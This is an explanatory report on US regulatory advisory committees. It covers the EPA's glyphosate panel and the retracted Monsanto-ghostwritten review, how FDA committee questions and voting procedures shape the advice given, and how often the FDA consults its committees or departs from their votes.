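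CropLife gained little if it was hoping for a friendlier panel. The FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel (2017) listed 15 scientists in its final report, five of them panel members and ten from the larger pool, and they disagreed sharply. Some supported the EPA's conclusion. DTN's *Glyphosate Report Released* (2017) reported that others thought the agency's own guidelines called for a finding of "suggestive" evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. Marion Ehrich, a toxicologist who sided with the EPA, was surprised by the controversy. Agri-Pulse's *Glyphosate panel split on chemical's carcinogenicity* quoted Portier, who stayed on the panel, as saying that "rarely does a panel disagree as much as this one".

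Three of the panelists, Luoping Zhang, Emanuela Taioli and Lianne Sheppard, later pooled the studies of people exposed to glyphosate. In 2019 they and two colleagues reported that the most heavily exposed groups had a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. The EPA kept its conclusion on cancer, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 2022, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines, as some of the panelists had pointed out. The EPA then began a new assessment.

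### The review paper that Monsanto helped write

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate's safety by three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Other researchers cited the review more than 600 times, which put it among the top 0.1% of most-cited papers on glyphosate.

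Lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancers obtained internal Monsanto emails, which became public in 2017. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. The journal that published the review did not act until July 2025, when two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, formally asked it for a retraction. The retraction appeared online that November (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). Martin van den Berg, the editor responsible, said that nobody had brought the problem to him before.

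His notice states that uncredited Monsanto employees apparently helped write the paper, and that it relied on the company's unpublished studies to conclude that glyphosate did not cause cancer, although other studies existed. The notice also raises the possibility that Monsanto made undisclosed payments to the authors, according to Nestle (2026). Bayer replied that the paper's acknowledgments thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. Williams's college investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

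In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called on the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that nobody has found a scientific flaw in the retracted review, and that later reviewers with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. Many in the group are university toxicologists, but five are current or retired staff of the consulting firm Exponent, and two are current or retired staff of the chemical company Dow. They are right that the retraction does not show glyphosate to be dangerous. But readers gave the review more weight because its authors appeared independent, and a journal has good reason to withdraw a paper that misled readers about who wrote it.

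Borgert and colleagues also say that the paper left out some studies because its authors could not get access to proprietary data, and that the paper disclosed this. When companies own the original studies, outside reviewers can assess only what the companies choose to share. The EPA holds the study reports, so it can do without a published summary of them. An EPA spokesman told The New Lede that the agency's new assessment would not rely on the retracted paper (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). Doctors, judges and advisory panel members are more likely to depend on published summaries.

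### Who should pay for testing

The simplest argument for company-funded testing is cost. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial supporting a new drug's approval cost $19 million, and the drugs they studied had more than two such trials each. The FDA typically approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so public funding of these trials would cost taxpayers around $2 billion a year, not counting trials of drugs that failed. Company funding also places the burden of proof on the business that will profit from the product.

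Relying on company evidence can also give regulators better access to the data. An agency can refuse approval until a company hands over its records, but it has little leverage over a university. In 2016 the EPA wanted to use a Columbia University study that linked the insecticide chlorpyrifos to harm in children exposed before birth. The researchers had declined to share their raw data, citing the families' privacy. The FIFRA panel questioned how the EPA planned to use the study, and the industry welcomed this in AgroPages' *CropLife America* (2016). Academic laboratories also seldom follow Good Laboratory Practice, which gives companies an easy objection to their results.

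The case for independent studies depends less on fraud than on the choices an honest company makes. The company chooses which doses to test, what to compare its product with and how long to follow the subjects, except where an agency's guidelines specify these. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that evaluates medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely to report favorable results than other studies. Standard measures of quality did not explain the difference. Some of it could arise because companies drop products early if they don't expect them to work. But inspectors and quality assurance units would not catch bias in a study's design.

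Independent testing makes the most sense when the required studies leave a gap. The studies on glyphosate mostly tested the active ingredient, but farmers and gardeners use products that mix it with other chemicals. The EPA's 2016 issue paper included a plan to study both the ingredient and the products with the National Toxicology Program, a federal body that tests chemicals. CropLife objected to the plan in its comments to the agency, *EPA on FIFRA SAP* (2016). An industry that pays for the required tests has an interest in limiting what else regulators investigate.

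Industry can also help fund research without controlling it. The Health Effects Institute, a research organization in Boston, gets its core funding from the EPA and the motor industry in roughly equal shares, and neither controls its results. In the 1990s companies attacked two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, because the researchers would not release confidential data on the people they had followed. The institute arranged for a separate team to reanalyze the data in private, and in 2000 that team largely confirmed the findings. The work took about three years, so an agency could use this kind of check only for the few studies on which a major decision depends.

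## How committees are asked questions and how they vote

Agency staff write the questions that advisory committees answer. An FDA committee usually gets between two and six. If the chair wants a vote on another question, FDA's guidance document *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) advises checking with agency officials first. A new question could stray from the announced topic or involve a company that staff did not consider when they screened members for conflicts of interest.

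### How wording changes the answer

In February 1998 an FDA committee voted twice on each of four proposed uses of the antibiotic Synercid. The first vote was on whether the data showed that the drug was safe and effective for that use, and the second was on whether to recommend approval. One use was against vancomycin-resistant enterococcus, bacteria that resist an important antibiotic for serious infections. The committee voted 7 to 3 that the data did not show safety and effectiveness for this use, then 9 to 1 to recommend approving it. At least six of the ten members must have voted no on the evidence and yes on approval. Those votes can be consistent, because a doctor whose patients have few other options may accept weaker proof. Anyone who heard only one result would have misunderstood the committee's advice.

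Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie (2019), in *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees*, sorted the questions from 144 drug meetings between January 2011 and August 2016. At only 20% of the meetings, the FDA asked directly whether it should approve the product. Including indirect questions, such as whether a drug's benefits and risks "support the approval of this application", raises the share to 66%. At the other meetings, the agency didn't ask for a recommendation on approval, though it might ask whether trials had shown a meaningful benefit. The use of direct questions depended heavily on which FDA division ran the meeting. The cardiovascular committee got a direct question at every meeting, while the cancer committee got one at only 1 of its 25 meetings.

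The FDA's medical device panels used to choose between approval, approval with conditions and rejection. Since May 2010 they have voted separately on whether a device is safe, whether it is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA explained that members knew more about the science than about regulation, and that their votes on approval had not always matched their discussions. Gulfo and colleagues reply that the law calls for recommendations on approval, and that the panels discussed the science just as fully before the change. The FDA has a point about expertise, because a cardiologist isn't trained in what a statute requires. But the agency now has to combine the answers itself, and its decision can depend heavily on how it does so, as the Synercid votes show.

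A question can also leave out what matters most to the decision. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether Study 302 of aducanumab, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA later approved aducanumab because it removed amyloid plaque, a justification it had not asked the committee to assess. Sean Tunis, a physician who has worked at both the FDA and Medicare, said the agency had also been swayed by patients' great need for a new treatment after 17 years without one, according to AJMC, a managed care journal.

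The FDA guidance recommends questions with few qualifications, no leading language and no double negatives. It also advises officials to explain a question before the vote and, if possible, include it in the briefing materials. These are sensible precautions against confusion, but they do not help an agency decide whether to ask about the evidence or about approval, since it can word either question clearly.

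### Votes, letters and minutes

FDA committee members vote yes, no or abstain. Staff read each member's name and vote into the public record, and members can then explain their choices. The EPA's committees mostly give their advice in writing. CASAC members draft answers to the charge questions, discuss them in public and agree on a letter to the Administrator, with their individual comments attached. The SAB also sends a letter and report, which a panel of specialists usually drafts and the full board reviews.

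A consensus letter can answer questions that need more than a yes or no. In March 2022 CASAC advised the EPA on the annual limit for fine particles, then 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air. All the members agreed that the limit should be lower. Most favored 8 to 10 micrograms, while a minority preferred 10 to 11. A vote on whether to lower the limit would have been unanimous, but it would not have told the Administrator how far to lower it. A disadvantage of consensus letters is that members who disagree may settle on wording vague enough for all of them to accept. Their individual comments can reveal this to readers who take the time to read them.

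The FIFRA panel neither votes nor has to reach a consensus. Its members discuss each charge question, and the panel publishes minutes that set out their opinions. This format suits a subject on which experts disagree for several reasons, as they did over glyphosate. But a reader who sees an opinion attributed to "some" members cannot tell whether 15 scientists split 8 to 7 or 12 to 3. This makes it easier for an agency to present the side it prefers as the panel's main advice.

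### The switch to simultaneous voting

Until 2007, members of FDA committees usually voted aloud, one after another around the table. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the doctor who had to start said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." At the end of July 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous voting, at first by show of hands and later with electronic buttons. It published draft guidance on the change, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings*, that November.

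The FDA worried that early votes would sway later ones, especially in front of an emotional audience, and that remarks during a vote could change how later members understood the question. It rejected secret ballots so that the public could connect each opinion with the expert who held it. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call the new method "secret-public" voting, because members choose without seeing one another's votes and the FDA then reveals them.

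A permanently secret ballot would protect a member who feared losing a company's research contracts, but a member who owned the company's shares would still gain from an approval. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) makes this distinction and argues that public votes at least let outsiders compare members' votes with their financial ties. All the research on conflicts of interest and votes depends on public voting records.

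Another flaw of voting aloud was that members could attach conditions to a yes and the chair would still count it as a yes. At the 2005 meeting on COX-2 painkillers, the panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn over heart risks, could return to the market. Of the 17, one would allow only a lower dose, one would allow the drug only for children, and two wanted unspecified restrictions. Urfalino and Costa treat these four votes as answers to a different question, which leaves 13 in favor and 15 against.

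They examined 38 votes from 2005 up to the switch, and conditional answers changed only this result. In most of the others, the majority was too large for them to matter. After the switch, abstentions rose from 0.5% of individual votes to 4.1%, perhaps because members could no longer give a qualified yes. Members can still describe their conditions after voting, but they must first choose the answer closer to their opinion.

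### Whether earlier votes swayed later ones

Three studies compare votes before and after the switch, and all three found fewer unanimous votes afterwards. They are Urfalino and Costa's study, Newham and Midjord's *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2021), and *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, published in *Management Science*.

| Study | Questions put to a vote | Unanimous before | Unanimous after |
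|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 121, from 2005 to 2009 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 813, from 1996 to 2014 | 48% | 29% |
| *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 1,091, from 1999 to 2016 | 45% | 26% |

The three studies share many of the same meetings, so they don't independently confirm the result. In the smallest study, the fall in unanimous votes could easily be chance. Majorities of at least 75%, including unanimous ones, made up 69% of that study's results before the switch and 71% after, so experts agreed about as often as before, but more panels had one or two dissenters.

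Committee members may agree because they copied one another or because the evidence is good. To help distinguish the two, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model of 10,466 individual votes. In the model, each member forms a private judgment of the drug, which is wrong about 20% of the time, and votes yes only if at least 58% sure that yes is correct. Some members use only their own judgment, while others also consider the votes they have heard. Newham and Midjord use simultaneous votes, in which nobody can follow anyone else, to estimate how well informed and how cautious members are. They then use the order of yes and no votes in the older meetings to help estimate how many members were following others.

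For example, suppose the first voter judges independently and is right 80% of the time. The second voter privately puts the chance that yes is correct at 40%, too low to vote yes. After hearing the first voter's yes, the second should raise that estimate to 73% and vote yes too. The third voter then hears two yes votes, although only one reflects an independent judgment. It can be rational for each member to follow a colleague, but the agency then loses information about what members concluded on their own.

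Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members were willing to follow earlier votes, and that 9% of votes in the old system, where members voted in turn, went against the member's own judgment. On a panel of 12, that is about one vote per question. Temporary members were more likely to be followers (55%) than regular members (38%). In simulations that start with even odds, voting in turn raised the average majority from 80% to 88%, so it mainly made agreement look stronger than it was.

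The model leaves out the hours of discussion before a vote, which *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines using transcripts of 563 meetings on drugs and devices. The range of subjects covered in each discussion, measured with a computer model of word meanings, widened after the switch. Members also directed more of their questions to one another (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and shared the speaking time more equally. The suggested reason is that members who will not hear their colleagues' votes have to learn their views beforehand. Broader discussion accounted for 52.5% of the estimated fall in unanimity, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant.

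Recommendations may have improved too. Among drugs that committees endorsed and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those from before the switch later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% of those from after it. But this comparison involves only 11 withdrawn drugs, and problems with the later drugs had had less time to emerge. For drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. This difference remained significant after adjustment for time on the market.

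The biggest weakness is that every committee switched at once, so there is no comparison group. Congress also tightened the conflict-of-interest rules and gave the FDA new powers over drug safety in 2007. The findings on discussion held up when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch. That makes slow trends a less likely explanation but does not rule out other changes made that year.

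Simultaneous voting also doesn't change the order in which members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analyzes split votes on one device panel from 1997 to 2005, where members' seats determined when they spoke. Those who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. This suggests that late voters didn't simply join the majority, although excluding unanimous votes removes the cases in which everyone followed. Early speakers may have persuaded enough colleagues to form the majority. A chair could reduce this advantage by changing who speaks first on each question.

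### Whether to vote at all

FDA committees have long held some meetings without a vote. Of 281 meetings on single drugs between 2001 and 2010, 100 had no vote, according to a count by the consulting firm McKinsey that Gulfo and colleagues reproduce. The practice became controversial when Robert Califf, FDA commissioner from 2022 to 2025, proposed making it more common. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that he wanted to emphasize discussion and move away from "gladiator votes", which reduce a meeting to one yes-or-no decision. It also describes a meeting on opioids without a vote that showed the difficulties of this approach.

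In February 2024, several other FDA officials argued for keeping votes because they make a committee's position clear, according to Eglovitch (2024), *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*. Peter Stein, who ran the office that reviews new drugs, said his divisions were under no pressure to hold meetings either with or without votes. He considered a vote largely a way to learn what members think, according to Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform*. The FDA therefore had no settled policy of voting less.

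The case against voting is that a tally leaves out most of what members said. A reluctant yes counts the same as an enthusiastic one, and news reports and investors focus on the number. Tunis said some people feel that votes "box you in" and that the discussion is more useful to regulators and the public. A close vote is especially easy to misread, because a majority of one can look like an endorsement when it mostly reflects uncertainty.

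Outside groups nevertheless defended votes when the FDA asked for comments in 2024. Peter Lurie's consumer group, CSPI, urged the agency to keep them, and Public Citizen's *Comments at the FDA's Public Meeting* suggested that it might even hold more. Industry representatives also supported voting, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees*. Companies and their critics are frequent opponents, but both have reason to support votes, which let them show when the agency has gone against its advisers. Without a vote, officials can more easily claim that the committee agreed with them.

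A rating scale would still give a countable result but lose less detail than a yes-or-no vote. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered having FDA advisers score each question, for example from one to nine, but found the idea too novel and formal to recommend. Medicare's advisory committee later adopted ratings. Tunis said that many experts who had criticized evidence in private would not do so in public, and that a rating let the committee assess the evidence without appearing to make the decision. Ratings would also have recorded some of the reservations that FDA committee members once had to add to a spoken yes vote.

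### The peptide votes of July 2026

The FDA asked its compounding committee, to which it had appointed many peptide prescribers that spring, to vote yes or no on whether to recommend adding each of seven peptides to the 503A Bulks List. The list names ingredients that pharmacies may use to make medicines for individual patients. On July 23, narrow majorities voted yes on four: KPV and TB-500 for healing wounds, BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis and MOTs-C for weight loss. Fidler (2026) notes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that none had been rigorously tested for these uses. So few members were eligible to vote on each peptide that one or two changed votes might have altered a result.

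An FDA regulation gives four criteria for the list: how well chemists can characterize the substance, how safe it is, what evidence there is that it works, and how long pharmacies have used it in compounding. Members had to combine all four in answering a single question, and they could also weigh other considerations, such as patient access, which Asare Christian cited. A member could vote yes because of patient access while agreeing with the FDA's scientists that nobody had shown the peptide to work.

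If the committee had voted separately on safety and effectiveness before voting on the list, the results would have shown such a difference, as the two votes on Synercid did. The FDA had restricted these four peptides three years earlier because of safety concerns. The July tallies do not show whether the majority thought those concerns were mistaken or thought access mattered more.

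## How often the FDA consults its committees and departs from their advice

The FDA has complete discretion over whether to consult a committee about a drug and whether to follow its advice, according to RAPS. But when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, it has to explain why in writing, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, though the explanation can be quite general. The FDA division reviewing the drug usually decides whether to consult a committee, and it may call a meeting if it has doubts about safety or the data, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*.

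As commissioner, Robert Califf defended the FDA's freedom to reject its committees' advice. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen newsletter, quotes him as saying in 2023 that approval decisions "should be made by full-time civil servants".

### The decline from 2010 to 2021

The FDA's human drug committees met 409 times from 2010 to 2021, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023). The annual number of meetings peaked at 50 in 2012 and was 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on approving a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021, and meetings without a vote on any regulatory decision fell from 14 in 2011 to one in 2021.

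An earlier paper, *Unwanted Advice?* (Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim, 2022), covered only drugs that the FDA approved. Committees had reviewed 55% of the new drugs approved in 2010 and 59% in 2011, but only 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. From 2010 to 2021, they reviewed 114 of 482 drugs, or 24% (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade*). The percentage fell faster than the number of meetings partly because the FDA was approving more new drugs each year.

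The pandemic probably explains little of the decline, since committees can meet by video. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have become more selective about calling meetings because they take so much work, or may rely more on its own reviewers. The rate of agreement stayed fairly steady, though it might have fallen if the FDA had kept only the hardest cases for its committees.

### Fewer meetings in 2025, then a partial return

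The FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, compared with 38 in 2024 and 29 in 2023, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026), an article in the health news outlet STAT. Genevieve Kanter calculated that meetings about drugs fell by 72%.

Staff cuts caused some of the drop in meetings. In April 2025 the health department fired most of the people who knew how to organize them. A hiring freeze then kept the FDA from recruiting temporary specialists for a cancer meeting in May, according to an agency insider quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

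Officials also canceled planned meetings. In July 2025 the FDA told Sydnexis to prepare for a September meeting on its treatment for childhood myopia. The company told STAT that it had spent millions of dollars preparing by August, when the agency canceled the meeting. The FDA rejected the drug in October.

By September, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, was saying that the agency "would like to get away" from committee meetings on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He thought the meetings took a lot of work and were useful mainly for letting the public see how the FDA operated. He argued that they were redundant because the agency had begun publishing the letters it sends to companies when it rejects their drugs. He wanted committees to discuss broader questions instead, such as which outcomes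 to measure in trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

Tidmarsh had a point about the broader questions, because one good discussion of how to measure Duchenne could help every company working on the disease. His argument about the letters was weaker. Peter Lurie replied that the letters disclose decisions the FDA has already made, while meetings let outsiders advise the agency beforehand. The letters also cover only rejections, so they cannot replace a public discussion of a drug the FDA is about to approve.

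Tidmarsh later seemed to retreat from his comments, and he resigned in November. But no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and April 30, 2026, when advisers met to discuss two AstraZeneca cancer drugs. *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026), a BioSpace article, quotes a consultant who thought it was too early to call this a return of the committees, given the FDA's unstable leadership and limited pool of experts.

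More meetings followed Makary's resignation in May. His temporary successor, Diamantas, and the acting head of the biologics center had both said publicly that they wanted more committee meetings, according to BioSpace. In June a panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The FDA also promised Sydnexis a new meeting. Diamantas has now left too, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent chief for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

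The government also closed many committees in 2025. In *Expertise at Risk*, an article about the health department, Rangan (2025) counts 79 committees terminated and 23 inactive by July. But GAO found that the FDA still had about 30 committees in March 2026, so it held fewer meetings mainly because existing committees sat idle.

### Invited panels outside the Act

While its committees were idle, the FDA sought outside advice through "expert panels". In July 2025 it held panels on hormone therapy for menopause and on the use of certain antidepressants in pregnancy. Each panelist gave a short presentation, and the panels did not deliberate or answer charge questions. According to *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026), the FDA did not screen panelists for conflicts of interest beforehand.

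Makary wanted to remove the most serious warning from hormone therapy products, and critics accused him of filling that panel with people who agreed with him. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research group, said the public had no chance to review the materials or comment. In November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, and Makary said the change was based on the panel.

FDA officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to these panels. A 1993 appeals court ruling gives their position some support, since it held that the Act covers a group asked for advice "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals". The FDA's website says individual panelists may offer recommendations, and Daval and Kesselheim suspect the agency chose that wording to keep the panels outside the Act. They argue that a court might disregard that wording because the panels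 make the FDA's decisions appear to have committee support.

The Energy Department lost a similar argument over its Climate Working Group, but that group wrote a joint report, so it is easier to treat as a committee than a panel whose members give separate presentations. Kanter thinks the FDA's panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough at stake to sue. Even a successful lawsuit might only force the agency to screen panelists and publish documents, leaving it free to invite people whose opinions it already knows.

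### How often the FDA follows a vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA's decision agreed with the committee 78% of the time. When they disagreed, the FDA was stricter in about three-quarters of cases, usually by not approving a product the committee supported.

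Daval and colleagues found more agreement. By November 30, 2022, the FDA had followed 262 of 298 votes (88%). For new drugs, they found the opposite pattern of disagreement, with the FDA following 97% of the votes for approval but only 67% of the votes against.

Whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its committees depends largely on how long researchers wait before checking what it did. Zhang and colleagues checked after one year. Daval and colleagues checked new-drug votes after one year and again in November 2022. For the later check, they left out eight votes that a second committee meeting had superseded.

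| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Total | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 of them (73%) the FDA was stricter than the committee, almost the same proportion as in Zhang's study. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug that the committee had voted against. So the FDA could look cautious in one study and permissive in the other without having changed its behavior.

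An agency can ask the sponsor for more data before deciding, but a committee has to vote on the day it meets. BioWorld reports that Zhang and colleagues gave this as a reason why the FDA appeared stricter. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) notes that 29 of the 48 new products in Zhang's study that the FDA at first held back later won approval. Counting those 29 as agreements raises the agreement rate in Zhang's study from 78% to about 86%. This adjustment is rough, because a longer follow-up would also find products that the FDA approved years after a negative vote.

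The two studies also cover different products. Zhang included medical devices, while Daval included only prescription drugs. Their results differ most on safety measures, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a drug. Zhang counted 13 disagreements in 27 safety votes, and in 12 of the 13 the FDA failed to act within a year on a measure the committee wanted. Daval found only three disagreements in 26. But safety votes were a small part of Zhang's sample, and the FDA still disagreed with 20% of the others.

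The most recent figures cover too few votes to show a trend. The investment bank Jefferies, using a narrower definition than STAT's, counted seven committee votes in 2025, and the FDA went against three of them. From 2020 to 2024, the agency went against 16% of votes. At that rate, the FDA would go against at least three of seven votes about 9% of the time by chance.

### What agreement cannot show

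The FDA's decisions would sometimes match committee votes even if the votes had no influence. In Daval's data, 71% of the new-drug votes favored approval, and the FDA eventually approved 78% of the drugs. At those rates, unrelated votes and decisions would match about 62% of the time. They actually matched 88% of the time, but this may be because committees persuade the FDA or because they predict what it was going to do anyway. Members read the agency's briefing document before they vote, so they often know which way its reviewers lean.

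The FDA also controls when its committees can disagree with it, because it decides whether to consult them. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorized that dose without consulting the committee again. A second negative vote would have been embarrassing, but without another meeting the agency had no second vote to overrule.

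The agency also writes the questions and selects the members. Three FDA officials told STAT that the White House now has to approve new committee members, a process that career staff used to handle. Choosing members likely to agree with the agency could raise the agreement rate while making the advice less useful. Zhang and colleagues had to reduce each meeting to a single vote, and Audrey Zhang told Brennan that this misses any hesitation members expressed.

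Agreement between a committee and the FDA also doesn't prove that a decision was right, because both usually rely on the same trials. The committee that supported the antibiotic Ketek in 2003 did not know that some of the trial data had been invented. The FDA followed the committee's advice and approved the drug in 2004. In 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, it followed a later panel's advice and withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

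Cases in which the FDA had already taken a position are a better test of influence, and two came before the same committee in July 2026. RAPS reports that members voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne, and 10 to 3 in favor of RP1, Replimune's melanoma treatment. According to *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel* (Gardner, 2026), the FDA had rejected deramiocel once and RP1 twice, and its scientists still had concerns about RP1. In August, RAPS reported that the agency had approved a controversial cancer drug after rejecting it twice, which matches RP1's history.

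The committee may have changed the FDA's mind about RP1, but the officials in charge had also changed since the last rejection. The vote on deramiocel is even harder to interpret, because the FDA might well have rejected the treatment without a meeting. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reports that the FDA rejected it again in November and accused Capricor of serious violations in its main study, including breaches of the rules that keep patients and researchers from knowing who receives the treatment. The committee had only four standing members that month, so temporary members cast most of the votes on both products unless the FDA filled more seats just beforehand.

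### The aducanumab decision

The FDA's best-known departure from its advisers' recommendation came when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In the last vote of the November 2020 meeting, members considered whether Study 302, in light of everything else they had heard, could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee Meetings* describes this as ten votes against approval, which is a fair summary of the members' advice, although the FDA never asked them to vote on approval.

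On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab through its accelerated approval program. The program lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain. At the November meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so members had no reason to debate whether it was a good one.

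Three members of the committee resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School. Knopman had not taken part in the November meeting because he had worked on one of the trials. Kesselheim told The New York Times that "this might be the worst approval decision that the FDA has made". He later helped write both of Daval's studies, so much of the evidence on how the FDA uses its committees comes partly from one of its critics. But the counts come from public records, and the finding that the FDA usually follows its advisers does little to support a critic's case.

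The FDA's drug center accepted that the two large trials left doubt about whether aducanumab helped patients. It argued that the drug had consistently reduced amyloid, with larger reductions at higher doses, and that people with Alzheimer's had few other options. It also published a response to the committee's concerns, which Daval and colleagues thought was a good model for other cases, even though they disagreed with the decision.

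The FDA's explanation would have been more convincing if it had gone back to the committee. Accelerated approval raised a new scientific question, and the agency's own statisticians had found that patients who lost more plaque did not reliably do better. A second meeting would have delayed a drug that many patients wanted, but it would have let members say whether they accepted the new justification.

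Aducanumab sold poorly. In July 2021 the FDA narrowed the drug's recommended use to people in the early stages of the disease, like those in the trials. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, decided to cover the drug only for patients in approved studies. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. The company said it was changing its priorities and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. As a result, nobody found out whether the drug's effect on amyloid helped patients.

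Lecanemab, a similar drug from Eisai and Biogen, gave some support to the FDA's reasoning about amyloid. In a large trial, patients on lecanemab declined 0.45 points less over 18 months than those on a placebo, on the same 18-point scale used in the aducanumab trials. An FDA committee voted unanimously in 2023 that the trial confirmed a benefit. The result makes it more plausible that removing amyloid can slow the disease, but it does not show that aducanumab did so, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice such a small difference.

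### Other drugs approved against advice

*Unwanted Advice?* lists ten new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2021 after a negative vote. One of them, flibanserin, had won a second committee's support before its approval in 2015, so fewer than ten went against the latest advice. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event*, which also covers medical devices, counts six approvals after negative votes between 2017 and 2022. A low count is partly due to the FDA holding fewer votes.

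In 2019 the FDA's cancer committee voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on selinexor, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, until results from a larger trial were available. The FDA approved the drug that summer without waiting. Critics pointed out that 8.9% of patients in the earlier trial had died from side effects attributed to the drug. In the larger trial, adding selinexor to another treatment delayed the cancer's progress, and the FDA widened its approval in 2020. The result favors the FDA's decision, although the larger trial tested the drug in a different combination and in patients who had received fewer earlier treatments.

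In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, based on a small increase in a muscle protein, although a divided committee had found the evidence inadequate. The company missed the FDA's 2021 deadline for a confirmatory trial. Panobinostat, a myeloma drug, left the US market in 2022 without the confirmatory trials that the FDA had required.

In 2014, the committee advised the FDA to wait for a larger trial of olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, but the FDA approved it that year for a somewhat different group of patients. Later trials supported several other uses, and olaparib became an important cancer drug. But in 2022 its maker withdrew the use approved in 2014, after a trial suggested that those patients might live longer on chemotherapy.

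There are too few of these drugs to show whether the committees or the FDA had better judgment. The agency also had more information by the time it approved many of the drugs committees had opposed. In Daval's 2023 study, the median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The longer gap gave companies time to run new trials, and an approval based on those trials does not necessarily mean the FDA thought the committee had been wrong.

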